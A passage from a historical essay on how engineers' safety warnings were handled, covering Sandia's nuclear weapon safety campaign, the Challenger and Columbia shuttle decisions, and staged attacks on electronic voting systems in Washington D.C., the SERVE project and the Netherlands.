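One of the damaged boards was a type used in a new warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Sandia's managers immediately urged the government to stop production and recall the warheads. Only about five existed, and none had reached forces in the field, so engineers could fit them with fuses with little trouble.

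For later weapons, Sandia's engineers developed three principles. Isolation means surrounding the parts that can cause a detonation with barriers that keep out electrical energy. A bomb still has to work in war, so the barriers contain switches, called strong links, which stay locked until the right signal arrives. Incompatibility means choosing a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. A simple 28-volt current could operate older safety devices, but a strong link needs a particular pattern of pulses. Inoperability means that an essential part, called a weak link, fails permanently before the barriers do.

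Suppose the weak link fails at 300°C and the strong links hold until 600°C. A bomb in a growing fire will then be a dud well before current can get through the barriers. The engineers only need to make sure the parts fail in the right order, so they don't have to predict how the fire will spread. They have to ensure the same order of failure under crushing, shock and other kinds of damage.

### The Fowler letter

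Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. After reading the accident reports, he concluded that aircraft bombs were the most dangerous part of the stockpile, because many were kept ready on planes that could catch fire. He proposed refitting the older types with the new safety devices.

Peurifoy first met resistance at his own laboratory, Sandia. On 1 February 1974 a member of his staff presented the plan to Sandia's top managers, who were indifferent or opposed. Some objected that a refit would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones and that the money would be better spent on research. In April Peurifoy and his superior, Glenn Fowler, took the plan to Washington, where Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the weapons programme, listened but took no action.

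Fowler then put the warning in a letter to Graves dated 15 November 1974. He recommended that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon over the next decade and replace four others. In the meantime, he wanted the secretary of defence to be told of the risk, and the forces to keep these weapons on high alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Peurifoy later said that the letter caused an uproar in Washington because it had destroyed plausible deniability.

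The letter did not get any weapons taken off alert. In May 1975 the Pentagon approved a joint study of the entire stockpile. Stevens describes the response as mostly delaying tactics in the form of safety studies, but praises the technical quality of this one. Its working groups agreed with Sandia that older weapons would behave unpredictably in severe accidents, so although the study delayed action, it also left the Pentagon with less reason to doubt the warning.

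### The burned-board briefings

From 1975, Spray showed officials the damaged hardware in a secluded part of a building at Sandia. The exhibits included parts from real accidents as well as from tests. Graves and Don Cotter, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, were among the first to see them. According to Stevens, they reportedly became so angry that their comments "defied reason". Cotter, a former Sandia engineer, could presumably follow the technical argument, but he also had to defend the stockpile that Spray was calling unsafe.

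By mid-1985 Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people, an average of about nine per briefing. Only about 800 were from outside Sandia, though these included generals and several civilian heads of the armed services. By 1990 the total audience had reached about 5,000. These numbers are Stevens's own estimates, and there is little other evidence of what happened at the briefings. Martin Pfeiffer, a doctoral student, asked the government for records of the briefings and of the military's response to them, but the agency that now oversees the laboratories found none (Pfeiffer, in *Burned Board Briefing Nuclear Weapon Safety*).

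However well they were presented, the briefings could not prove that a fire would set off a bomb. A charred board showed that current might go somewhere unexpected, but not that it would reach the detonators, and Sandia could not say how often the bomb would explode. Harold Smith, a consultant to the Air Force, accepted that a fire would cause short circuits, but thought there would be so many that they would cut off power to the dangerous parts and leave the bomb unable to work. Stevens calls this naive, and Smith could not prove that the bomb would always fail.

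An earlier Sandia demonstration had avoided this difficulty because its audience could see the failure, whereas Spray's had to infer what a burned board might do inside a bomb. In 1970 Richard Shay, the Atomic Energy Commission's representative on a safety review of the Polaris submarine missile, feared that a knowledgeable sailor could tamper with the metal shields over the launch circuits and fire a missile. The other reviewers who had shared his concern withdrew their support after the Navy proposed some changes. With help from Sandia's metallurgists, Shay then showed officials how easy it was to get through the metal. Walske agreed to hear him, and the Navy eventually had to make changes costing millions of dollars.

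### Partial agreement, then two accidents

In 1977 Richard Brodie, a former Air Force colonel who had joined Sandia, drew up a schedule for refitting or replacing the weapons in order of risk. By March 1979 the Pentagon had endorsed the aim of a safer stockpile. But it accepted only two of the proposed refits, asked for more studies of ten weapon systems and excluded 17 others. It preferred to wait for replacements, and would allow refits only if they did not interfere with producing new weapons. In April 1980 Sandia's president told a House committee that the budget did not include the money.

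On 15 September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, the director of Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the result could have been worse than Chernobyl if the wind had been different. Three days after the fire, fuel began leaking from a missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile exploded the next morning, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and hurling its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Peurifoy went to the site as Sandia's representative.

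The Goldsboro accident, together with a fix that was already available, had been enough to get one type of bomb taken off deployment. This time the Air Force changed its procedures more than its weapons. Peurifoy briefed its inspector general in January 1981, and Stevens credits that officer's interest with improving firefighting at bomber bases and changing how crews started the engines of B-52s on alert. A programme to refit the Mark 28, one of the most widely deployed bombs, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

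### The Air Force's case

The Air Force and its allies in the Pentagon had reasonable arguments for delay. Refitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs would cost $360 million by one estimate, and the Defense Nuclear Agency warned that refits would probably take money from future weapons. At Peurifoy's rough figure of $100,000 per weapon, $360 million would pay for 3,600 bombs. In 1979, though, the Air Force was planning to spend at least $10 billion to equip B-52s with cruise missiles.

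Commanders also worried about readiness, since a bomb that failed to work in war would be useless as a deterrent. Experience gave them some reason to worry, because in the mid-1960s a safety mechanism in a submarine warhead had proved so unreliable that the Navy had almost no confidence the warhead would explode. Livermore spent four years trying to fix the mechanism and failed, so the government had to replace all the warheads.

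By the late 1980s the Air Force's best argument was that the danger had shrunk. It had stopped flying bombers on constant alert after the Thule crash, and there had been only one serious accident since. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser who argued with Air Force officers at the time, recalls them saying that fire control had improved since Grand Forks and that the few unmodified weapons would soon leave service anyway.

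Better firefighting lowers the risk, but it depends on crews reaching the plane in time, and at Grand Forks the wind had mattered more. Sandia's managers had also predicted in 1974 that replacements would make refits unnecessary, but some of the old weapons were still on alert fourteen years later. The cost argument seems stronger, because nobody knew how much a refit would reduce the chance of a nuclear explosion, or could show that it was the best use of the money. But the Air Force could keep flying the weapons while the argument continued, which left the burden of proof on Sandia.

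### From Sandia to the secretary of defence

In 1988 the dispute centred on the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile called the SRAM-A that B-52s carried on alert. In February Peurifoy, by then a vice-president of Sandia, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of weapons programmes at the Energy Department. He invited Wade to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, the top joint body of the Energy and Defense Departments, to see the evidence, but Wade did not reply.

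The Energy Department had meanwhile hired Moe to lead a review of how it managed nuclear safety, with Peurifoy as technical adviser. Moe's panel used the W69 as its main example and concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would stay unacceptably high until the government dealt with the problem. Moe briefed military and civilian officials, and later recalled that nothing much happened. Sandia's president also drafted a letter to an official senior to Wade, then softened it and sent it to Wade instead. Wade did not answer.

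The breakthrough came partly by luck, when Senator John Glenn of Ohio stopped at Sandia on 26 April 1989 while campaigning for a colleague. Peurifoy showed him a photograph of the Grand Forks fire, a list of the officials already briefed, and Moe's study. Glenn asked what James Watkins, the new energy secretary, thought of it. Peurifoy said Watkins did not know about it. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it with him.

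Moe then briefed Watkins, although Watkins's staff had urged him to leave out the alarming parts. According to Moe, Watkins said that an accident would embarrass the president and that he would speak to Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence. Almost fifteen years earlier, Fowler had asked for someone to warn the then secretary of defence.

Even Watkins did not get the missiles taken off alert immediately. The two departments ordered another study of the W69, and Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who helped set the study's terms, required numerical estimates of the risk. Energy officials also tried to mention the warhead in their annual safety report to President Bush. The Washington Post later reported that Pentagon objections had delayed the report for more than three months.

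In the spring of 1990 congressional committees questioned the directors of the three weapons laboratories, who all expressed concern about the W69. On 25 May R. Jeffrey Smith described the dispute in the Post and reported that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missiles on alert. In June the House Armed Services Committee asked the physicists Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes to examine the safety of nuclear weapons. The same month Cheney ordered crews to unload the missiles from alert bombers until the study was complete.

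The joint study confirmed in July that the warhead's safety was inadequate, and in December Cheney made permanent his ban on loading the missiles on alert bombers in peacetime. Later that month the Drell panel published its report, the first broad public account of how the government managed nuclear weapon safety. The panel recommended equipping the whole stockpile with the new electrical safety devices and with explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. It was concerned that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended.

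The order of events suggests that Cheney acted when he did because of political pressure. He had the missiles unloaded before either the study or the panel had reported, and within weeks of the hearings and the Post's story. Sandia's basic evidence had not changed much since 1975. By 1990 the Cold War was also ending, and so few of the old weapons remained that withdrawing them meant giving up much less than it would have in 1974. But without the tests, Moe and Watkins would have had little to complain about. The demonstration probably contributed to the decision, though it took a senator, a cabinet secretary and a newspaper to bring it to Cheney's attention.

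### New bombs

The same engineers had much more success with new weapons. Peurifoy required every new design to include the safety devices, and he refused to sign the Sandia release for any bomb or warhead that lacked them. Without his signature, a weapon could not enter the stockpile. In the second half of the 1970s, a new version of the B61 bomb had the electrical safety devices, and in 1981 a missile warhead with both those devices and the safer explosives entered service. By the late 1980s, new designs had replaced most of the weapons on Fowler's list.

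Besides having a veto, Peurifoy was asking for less. According to his notes, the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as it did not have to modify its current aircraft, give crews extra tasks or spend its own money. A new bomb could usually meet those conditions, but a refit meant withdrawing weapons from service and admitting that they had a fault. The contrast shows that the Air Force had no general objection to Sandia's findings, but not how much the veto achieved by itself.

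Peurifoy's control ended when a bomb left the factory. NATO kept some of the new B61s on alert under old F-4 fighters, which could not send the special signal in flight. Stevens suggested that the loading crew send it as late as possible before take-off. The Air Force instead bypassed the strong link when it loaded the bombs, so they stood on alert without one of their two safety features.

### Permissive action links

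An earlier Sandia device won approval much faster. Around 1960 the engineer Donald Wilkes invented a switch that would sit inside a weapon and close only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses. He meant it for safety. Two of his colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, who later objected to the burned boards, described it in a routine briefing to Harold Agnew, a physicist at Los Alamos.

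In December 1960 Agnew accompanied members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of NATO bases in Europe. The committee was worried about who really controlled American nuclear weapons that allied forces might use. Agnew realised that the coded switch could help, because nobody could arm a weapon without the code. The device became known as a permissive action link. The armed services had insisted on the word "permissive" instead of "prescribed".

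Three secret studies examined the idea in 1961, and some concluded that guards and procedures were enough. Meanwhile, Cotter and Smith showed prototypes to civilian and military agencies in Washington. Stevens does not say that Kennedy saw one of these demonstrations. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons deployed in support of NATO, and the Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work.

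The order came eighteen months after the tour, while Cheney's permanent ban came sixteen years after Fowler's letter. The lock was easier to understand than a charred circuit board, and the members of Congress had gone to Europe with the problem already in mind. Kennedy also stood to gain, because the lock gave him more control over the weapons. He could accept it without anyone admitting that American bombs had a dangerous fault, and the order came with funding.

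The engineers also had stronger allies in 1962. The Joint Committee could press both the president and the military, but Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s and the committee soon afterwards. Moe thinks the old commission might have forced the refits through sooner.

Kennedy's order did not cover the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have carried out most of a nuclear war. Its commanders resisted locks on their bombs for almost twenty years. The technology was much the same as in Europe, so the delay had more to do with the commanders' power to refuse it. When the command agreed, its bombers needed new control boxes, which Sandia supplied. Peurifoy quietly had his engineers include the generator for the special safety signal in them.

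## Engineers' warnings before the Challenger and Columbia disasters

Sandia's engineers argued for sixteen years about weapons that stayed on alert in the meantime, but Space Shuttle engineers had only hours or days to make their case because launches were scheduled. That deadline makes the shuttle the closest historical parallel to a company deciding whether to release a product on schedule.

### The night before the launch

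Two solid-fuel booster rockets helped lift the shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah and shipped them to Florida in segments. A pair of rubber O-rings, each about 38 feet around and a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. At ignition, the pressure bent the joint and opened a gap within a fraction of a second, and the O-rings had to spring into it before hot gas got through.

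On 27 January 1986 high winds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch to the next morning, when forecasters expected 26 to 29°F (about −3 to −2°C). No shuttle had flown in such cold. Thiokol's engineers met that afternoon, and the company raised their concerns with NASA. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* lists 34 participants in the main conference call, which began at 8:45 p.m. Eighteen worked for Thiokol and 16 for the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, and nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

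Thiokol faxed 13 charts. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had inspected joints from earlier flights, explained that cold rubber is harder and springs back more slowly. He compared sealing the gap with it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, which would probably seal if the first failed within 0.17 seconds of ignition but probably would not after 0.33 seconds, so if cold slowed the first ring enough, both could fail.

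His best evidence came from a flight launched in January 1985 after an unusually cold spell. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching Challenger until the O-rings reached at least 53°F.

NASA officials objected that gas had also leaked past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the leaks, and that an O-ring had sealed at 30°F in two laboratory tests. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, complained that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said the rule might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation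 but would not launch against it.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson again argued against launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers decided that the evidence about the effect of cold was inconclusive. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the backup O-ring would work if the first one failed. At about 11 p.m. they told NASA to go ahead. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

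The officials with the final say were not told about this. Mulloy and his superior telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, at about 11:30 p.m. to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Gene Thomas, the launch director, later testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. He had good reason to say so after the disaster, but the warning clearly never reached him. Challenger took off at 11:38 the next morning. A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

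### Flights with and without damage

Shuttles had flown 24 times before, and engineers had examined the booster O-rings from every flight but one, whose boosters sank. Seven flights had damage in these joints. Among those seven, temperature seems unimportant. Four took place at 53 to 63°F and three at 70 to 75°F, and the two with the most damaged rings were the coldest and the warmest. The flights without damage change the picture:

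| Temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four of the coldest flights had damage, compared with 16% of the others. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be:

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%

This overstates the evidence a little, because it sets the dividing line after looking at the data. Even so, it is a strong trend.

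The people on the call linked leaks to temperature for only two flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Many textbooks say instead that they looked at a graph of only the seven damaged flights and so missed the trend. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley gave this account in 1989, in an introduction reprinted by Cherry, in *Challenger*. But Tufte (2021), a specialist in displaying data, found that the graph was not among the 13 charts. Two members of the commission's staff drew it after the accident. Tufte is more convincing here because the charts survive.

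The statisticians' own analysis does not depend on who saw the graph. They used logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes steadily with temperature. Fitted to the flight records in Simonoff (1999), which cover six joints per flight, the equation is roughly:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 5.09 − 0.116 × T

Here p is the chance of damage in any one joint and T is its temperature in °F. p is about 3% at 75°F, 26% at 53°F and 82% at 31°F, the launch temperature the statisticians used. A damaged ring may still seal, so they also estimated how often damage would lead to catastrophic failure. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at at least 13% at 31°F, and about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F.

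The 13% estimate is uncertain. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer, and the trend may not hold across that gap. The statisticians calculated a spread of possible values with a median of 13% and a mean of 16%, the mean being higher because some plausible values were much higher. They also had the advantage of knowing which part had failed. But if their estimate was about right, Challenger was likely to survive, and no honest chart could have proved beforehand that it would be lost.

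### Why the charts did not persuade NASA

Tufte blames the Challenger launch on the engineers' charts, which left out 92% of the launch temperatures and never showed damage and temperature together for all the flights. He believes nobody would have dared to launch after seeing all the data in one scatterplot.

Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, reply that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they had O-ring temperatures for only two flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none. They also argue that Tufte plotted the wrong effect. He scored all kinds of damage, whereas the engineers feared gas escaping past a ring that had not sealed. The two flights differed considerably in that respect, with jet black grease over long stretches of the joint after the cold flight and light grey grease over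 much shorter stretches after the warm one. They also say that Tufte mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, but this is doubtful because Dalal and his colleagues labelled the same figures as calculated joint temperatures.

Boisjoly had a personal stake in this dispute, but the reply seems right about the night of the call. The lack of careful analysis in the year before the call is harder to excuse. NASA could have looked up the weather at every launch, and the commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the flight history carefully. Tufte also expects too much of his scatterplot, because Marshall's managers could have answered that every damaged joint had held and that more damage did not mean failure.

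Thompson had tested this more directly in early 1985 by squeezing an O-ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But supporters of the launch could cite Thiokol's ground firings of full-size motors with O-rings at 47 to 52°F, which had not leaked, perhaps because gas pressure pushed the rings into place.

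A cruder experiment had far more effect after the accident. During a public hearing, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman clamped a piece of O-ring rubber, put it in ice water and showed that it did not spring back. Tufte points out that Feynman had no second piece at room temperature for comparison, but the demonstration made the front page of the New York Times. It was much easier to follow than Thompson's, and officials were no longer defending a plan to launch.

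In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Vaughan (2015) offers a different explanation, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. The O-rings were not supposed to erode. When one lost 0.053 inches on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers blamed a flaw in the putty that protected it, and the flights continued. Engineers explained or fixed new problems as they appeared, and each time the shuttle returned safely, the latest damage became part of the standard for judging later damage. Vaughan told Astronomy that this went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

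The records support her account. After a backup O-ring eroded in 1985, NASA placed a formal restriction on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. His project did not classify erosion as an anomaly, so the cases never went through the system that would have reported each one to Aldrich's office.

Her theory explains less well why the engineers, who had tolerated the same damage as everyone else, objected to this particular launch, but it does help explain why their objection sounded weak. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers believed that no shuttle should fly until somebody had found and fixed the problem. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying during a redesign, so they felt unable to reopen that decision and asked for a temperature limit instead. They then had to defend a limit of 53°F, which came from a single flight.

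### Who had to prove what

A contractor at a shuttle readiness review normally had to show that its equipment was safe. But Lund testified about the 27 January call, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said his team could not do so. Boisjoly described the call the same way. Feynman pointed out to him that proof had been impossible, since five of the joints had held.

The burden of proof matters most when a risk is neither negligible nor close to certain. With a 13% risk of failure, nobody could show that the launch was safe or that it would fail, so whichever side had to prove its case would lose. A sensible rule would also have required managers to weigh the risk against the drawbacks of waiting. In the first call that evening, Thiokol had suggested a delay only until noon or the afternoon.

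Some participants denied that the burden of proof had shifted. Brian Russell of Thiokol thought the call was much like an ordinary readiness review, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. But a similar exchange took place the next morning with Rockwell, the contractor that built the orbiter (the part that carried the crew). Rockwell saw ice all over the launch tower and told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight. NASA's engineers calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich did not take Rockwell's statement as a recommendation to stop. The ice played no part in the accident, but the Rogers Commission still criticised NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe.

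Thiokol's managers could probably have stopped the launch by repeating the company's recommendation against it, because Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

### Columbia and the foam test

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not see what damage it had done. They estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which NASA had checked only against debris hundreds of times smaller. The model predicted that the foam might have gone through the heat-shield tiles, but the engineers discounted this because Crater usually overestimated damage. For the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, they relied on tests with ice and judged that foam would do less damage because it is less dense.

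Engineers tried three times to have the military photograph the wing in orbit. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the effort after she could not find anyone who had officially required the pictures. Managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would request pictures, but the engineers needed the pictures to provide that evidence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had once again had to prove a situation unsafe. Ham had also remarked that there wasn't much anyone could do about a damaged wing, but the board found that if managers had discovered the hole early enough, a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been risky but feasible. On 1 February Columbia broke up on its way home, killing its crew of seven.

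Damage had again come to look acceptable because shuttles kept returning safely. Foam had come off on most of the flights that NASA had photographed well enough to check, and in October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank had dented a booster. Vaughan sees a decision-making process similar to the one before Challenger.

Even after the accident, Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, publicly doubted that foam could have destroyed Columbia. The piece weighed less than two pounds. But air slows loose foam very quickly, so the shuttle had run into it at more than 500 miles an hour:

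energy = ½ × mass × speed² = ½ × 0.76 kg × (237 m/s)² ≈ 21,000 joules

A 1.5-tonne car has about that much energy at 12 miles an hour.

On 7 July 2003, investigators at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas used a gas gun to fire a piece of foam similar to the one that hit Columbia, at about the same speed, at a wing panel from another shuttle. The foam broke a hole about 16 inches across, which convinced most of the remaining doubters. The test could not prove that Columbia's wing had broken in the same way, but the wreckage and the readings from the wing's sensors indicated damage in the same place.

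Running this test during Columbia's 16-day flight would have been very hard, because the investigators needed about five months to work out the size, speed and angle of the foam and to practise on cheaper fibreglass panels. NASA had a better opportunity after the strike in October 2002, or at almost any time in the twenty years before that. The institute had already fired small pieces of foam at shuttle tiles. NASA had also been willing to examine the heat shield after Challenger. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), a risk analyst recounts that NASA offered them a study of shuttle subsystems in 1988. The analyst examined the tiles because astronauts and a senior safety official were worried about them.

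A manager who wanted to test a wing panel would have had to risk destroying scarce flight hardware over a question that most colleagues considered settled. A broken panel would also have grounded the fleet while NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. A rule that no shuttle could fly after a serious foam strike until someone had tested a panel would have taken the decision about testing away from the people responsible for the schedule. NASA did ask engineers to find the cause of the October 2002 foam loss, but it moved their deadline to February 2003, after Columbia was due to land.

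## Staged attacks on voting systems

In 2010, election officials in Washington, D.C., invited outsiders to attack an online voting system days before voters were due to use it. Investigators of the Columbia disaster, by contrast, fired foam at a shuttle wing only after the shuttle had broken up. Computer scientists have given similar warnings about electronic voting in several countries, and officials have responded in different ways, so voting offers more cases to compare than nuclear weapons or space shuttles do.

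### The Washington trial

About 1,000 District of Columbia voters lived abroad or served in the armed forces, and slow post put their ballots at risk of arriving late. The District's election board developed a website where these voters could download a ballot, fill it in and send it back, and planned to use it in the November 2010 general election. The server would encrypt each ballot. After the election, officials would decrypt the ballots on a computer with no internet connection, print them and count them with the postal votes.

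The D.C. Board of Elections and Ethics held a mock election that anyone could attack, and published the voting software's source code and network plans. According to the board's *Making Reform a Reality* (2011), the software came in separate parts, so the board could drop one that proved insecure and still use the rest.

The trial opened on 28 September with three days' notice. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, took part with two doctoral students and a member of the university's technical staff. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how the team read the code for a few hours and found a small mistake in how the server handled uploaded ballots. Within 48 hours of the opening, they had near-complete control of the server. Halderman's first account, *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot*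 (Center for Information Technology Policy), gives the time as 36 hours.

The team replaced every ballot already cast in the mock election and rigged the server to replace later ones. Halderman told the city council that most of the votes went to evil robots from science fiction, according to the transcript in The Brad Blog's *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack* (2010). The team could see how nearly everyone had voted, because the server had kept unencrypted copies of the ballots. One stray file held 937 letters to real voters, with the credentials they would need in the real election. The team also got into network equipment, partly through an unchanged factory password, and watched the staff through unprotected security cameras.

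The team left one deliberate clue by making the website play the University of Michigan's fight song after each vote. Officials still took nearly two business days to notice the attack, and only after someone on a mailing list asked what tune the site played for successful voters. Officials later told the team that their intrusion alarms had not recorded the attack, and that they had not detected the team in the network equipment until the trial was over.

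The board cancelled online ballot return for the November election and kept the part of the site that let voters download blank ballots. There is good evidence that the attack caused this decision. In its own report, the board gives the failed test as the reason, and no other explanation stands out. Computer scientists had warned the city against online voting before the trial, but the board carried on until the attack, then changed course within days.

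### Luck, and what a clean result would have meant

The board might easily have reached the opposite decision. The server's logs showed only a few simple attempts by other testers. If Halderman's team had not taken part, the trial would probably have ended without a serious break-in, and real voters would have started using the system three days later.

An invented example shows how little a clean result would have proved. Suppose that 80% of such systems have a serious flaw, and that a public trial finds the flaw, if there is one, half the time. Then:

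chance of a flaw after a clean trial = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

The trial has lowered the chance of a flaw only from 80% to 67%. If the testers could find 90% of flaws, a clean result would lower it to about 29%. The value of an invited test therefore depends heavily on who takes part and how long they have. The same is true when companies test AI models before release.

### Email, fax and other states

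More than 900 voters received invitations to use the reduced system in November, and about 40 used it. They printed their ballots and returned them by post, fax or email, as District law allowed. The board had described fax and email as insecure and said neither kept a ballot secret.

At the council hearing, Susannah Goodman of the campaign group Common Cause pointed out that many faxes now also travel over the internet, and that nobody had opened the email servers to a similar test. Halderman thought email less dangerous than the website, because someone who broke into the website could change every vote at once. That is a good reason to stop the website first, but email still needed testing. Halderman and two other witnesses asked the council to ban internet voting by law, and suggested keeping email for voters who could not use the post.

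The District continued to accept ballots by email. DCist's *Some D.C. Residents Were Allowed To Vote By Email* reports that the board extended the option to about 500 voters in the June 2020 primary, after many people complained that their postal ballots had not arrived. Vote From Abroad's undated guide, *State voting rules for District Of Columbia*, lists email and fax among the ways citizens abroad can return a ballot.

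The trial had even less effect on other governments. Arizona and eight counties in West Virginia went ahead with plans for online voting that November, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *D.C. hacking raises questions about future of online voting* (2010). West Virginia's officials believed their system was safer because its code was secret, and 77 people had already used it in a primary without apparent trouble. Wolchok and colleagues considered the District's system technologically similar to those in other states, but officials elsewhere could still object that the students had broken into different software.

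### The officials' side

Officials had a good reason to want online voting, because slow mail was already keeping some people's votes from being counted, while a hacker might never attack a small election. FVAP (2015), the Pentagon office that helps absent voters, cites a 2001 government study in which first-class mail took between five days and a month. Almost two-thirds of the absentee ballots that officials disqualified had arrived too late. In 2003, mail from the United States to Iraq took 12 to 18 days, and a quarter of test letters took longer.

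Sending blank ballots over the internet removes about half of this delay without putting completed votes online. Since 2009, federal law has also required states to send ballots to these voters at least 45 days before an election. In 2010, completed ballots took about five days on average to travel home from military post offices abroad. The board could therefore give up online return with fairly little disadvantage to most of its voters.

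Some observers thought the source code had given the Michigan team an unrealistic advantage, and the board listed its release among the factors that had helped them. The attackers replied that a criminal could get the code from a dishonest insider or by breaking into a programmer's computer. The trial's rules also forbade them from infecting voters' computers or flooding the site with traffic, which real attackers could do. The objection is stronger if the trial is treated as a forecast, because the trial showed that outsiders could take over the election but not how likely anyone was to try it for a few hundred votes.

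The board also complained that the press had reported a break-in to an election system, when the students had attacked a test site built for the purpose. The complaint was fair. Officials who hold an open trial risk embarrassing headlines that they could avoid by not testing. Rokey Suleman, the board's executive director, said he was not disappointed and hoped to accept votes online by the 2012 presidential primary.

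### SERVE: a cancellation without an attack

In 2004 the Pentagon cancelled an online voting project after experts criticised its design. The $22 million Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE) would have let up to 100,000 military and overseas voters from seven states vote online that year. The Pentagon's Federal Voting Assistance Program had asked ten experts to review it, including some of the best-known opponents of electronic voting. One reviewer said in Government Executive's *Voted Down* (2004) that the program had knowingly chosen people who would call SERVE a bad idea.

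Four of the reviewers released their own report in January 2004, before the full group had finished. *Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), an article based on that report, argued that attackers anywhere in the world could infect voters' computers, imitate the voting website or overload it. No change to SERVE would help, because the weaknesses lay in personal computers and the internet itself. The article also opposed trying the system in a real election. If nobody noticed an attack, officials would take that as proof of safety and expand the system, even though a skilled attacker would leave no trace.

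Michael Shamos, a reviewer who supported internet voting, objected that the critics had guessed how likely attacks were. The critics admitted in their article that nobody could estimate the chance of a successful attack. The Pentagon at first said it was confident enough to proceed, according to CBS News' *Pentagon Votes 'No' On E-Balloting*. But on 30 January Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, ruled out using SERVE in the November election because the department could not ensure that the votes would be legitimate. *Pentagon Drops Plan To Test Internet Voting* (Keating, 2004) reported that by the end of March the Pentagon had also dropped the remaining experiment.

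*Defense Department axing Internet voting plans* (Garamone, 2004) reports that Wolfowitz would reconsider only if researchers could prove that the system protected the integrity of the vote. He had put the burden of proof on SERVE's supporters, whereas the shuttle engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. That helps explain why the critics succeeded without staging an attack. Politics also helped them, since the disputed Florida count of 2000 was recent and their report had reached the New York Times. Congress later repealed its requirement for an electronic voting project, and by 2015 the Pentagon had stopped exploring the idea.

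### The Netherlands: an attack on machines already in use

In the summer of 2006, a group of computer experts called We Do Not Trust Voting Computers began a campaign against the electronic voting machines that Dutch polling stations had used for many years. The group borrowed one machine from a town and bought two from another town. On 4 October, on live television, it replaced the control program of a Nedap machine in less than five minutes by swapping two chips. Machines of this kind recorded 90% of Dutch votes, according to EDRi's *European e-voting machines cracked by Dutch group* (2006).

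The government withdrew almost 1,200 machines before the parliamentary election that November, but these were made by Sdu, not Nedap. *Voting machines too insecure for Dutch election* (2006), a blog post, reports that they gave off a signal that an eavesdropper could use to learn how people voted. Sdu's machines made up only about a tenth of the country's voting machines, and Nedap's stayed in service.

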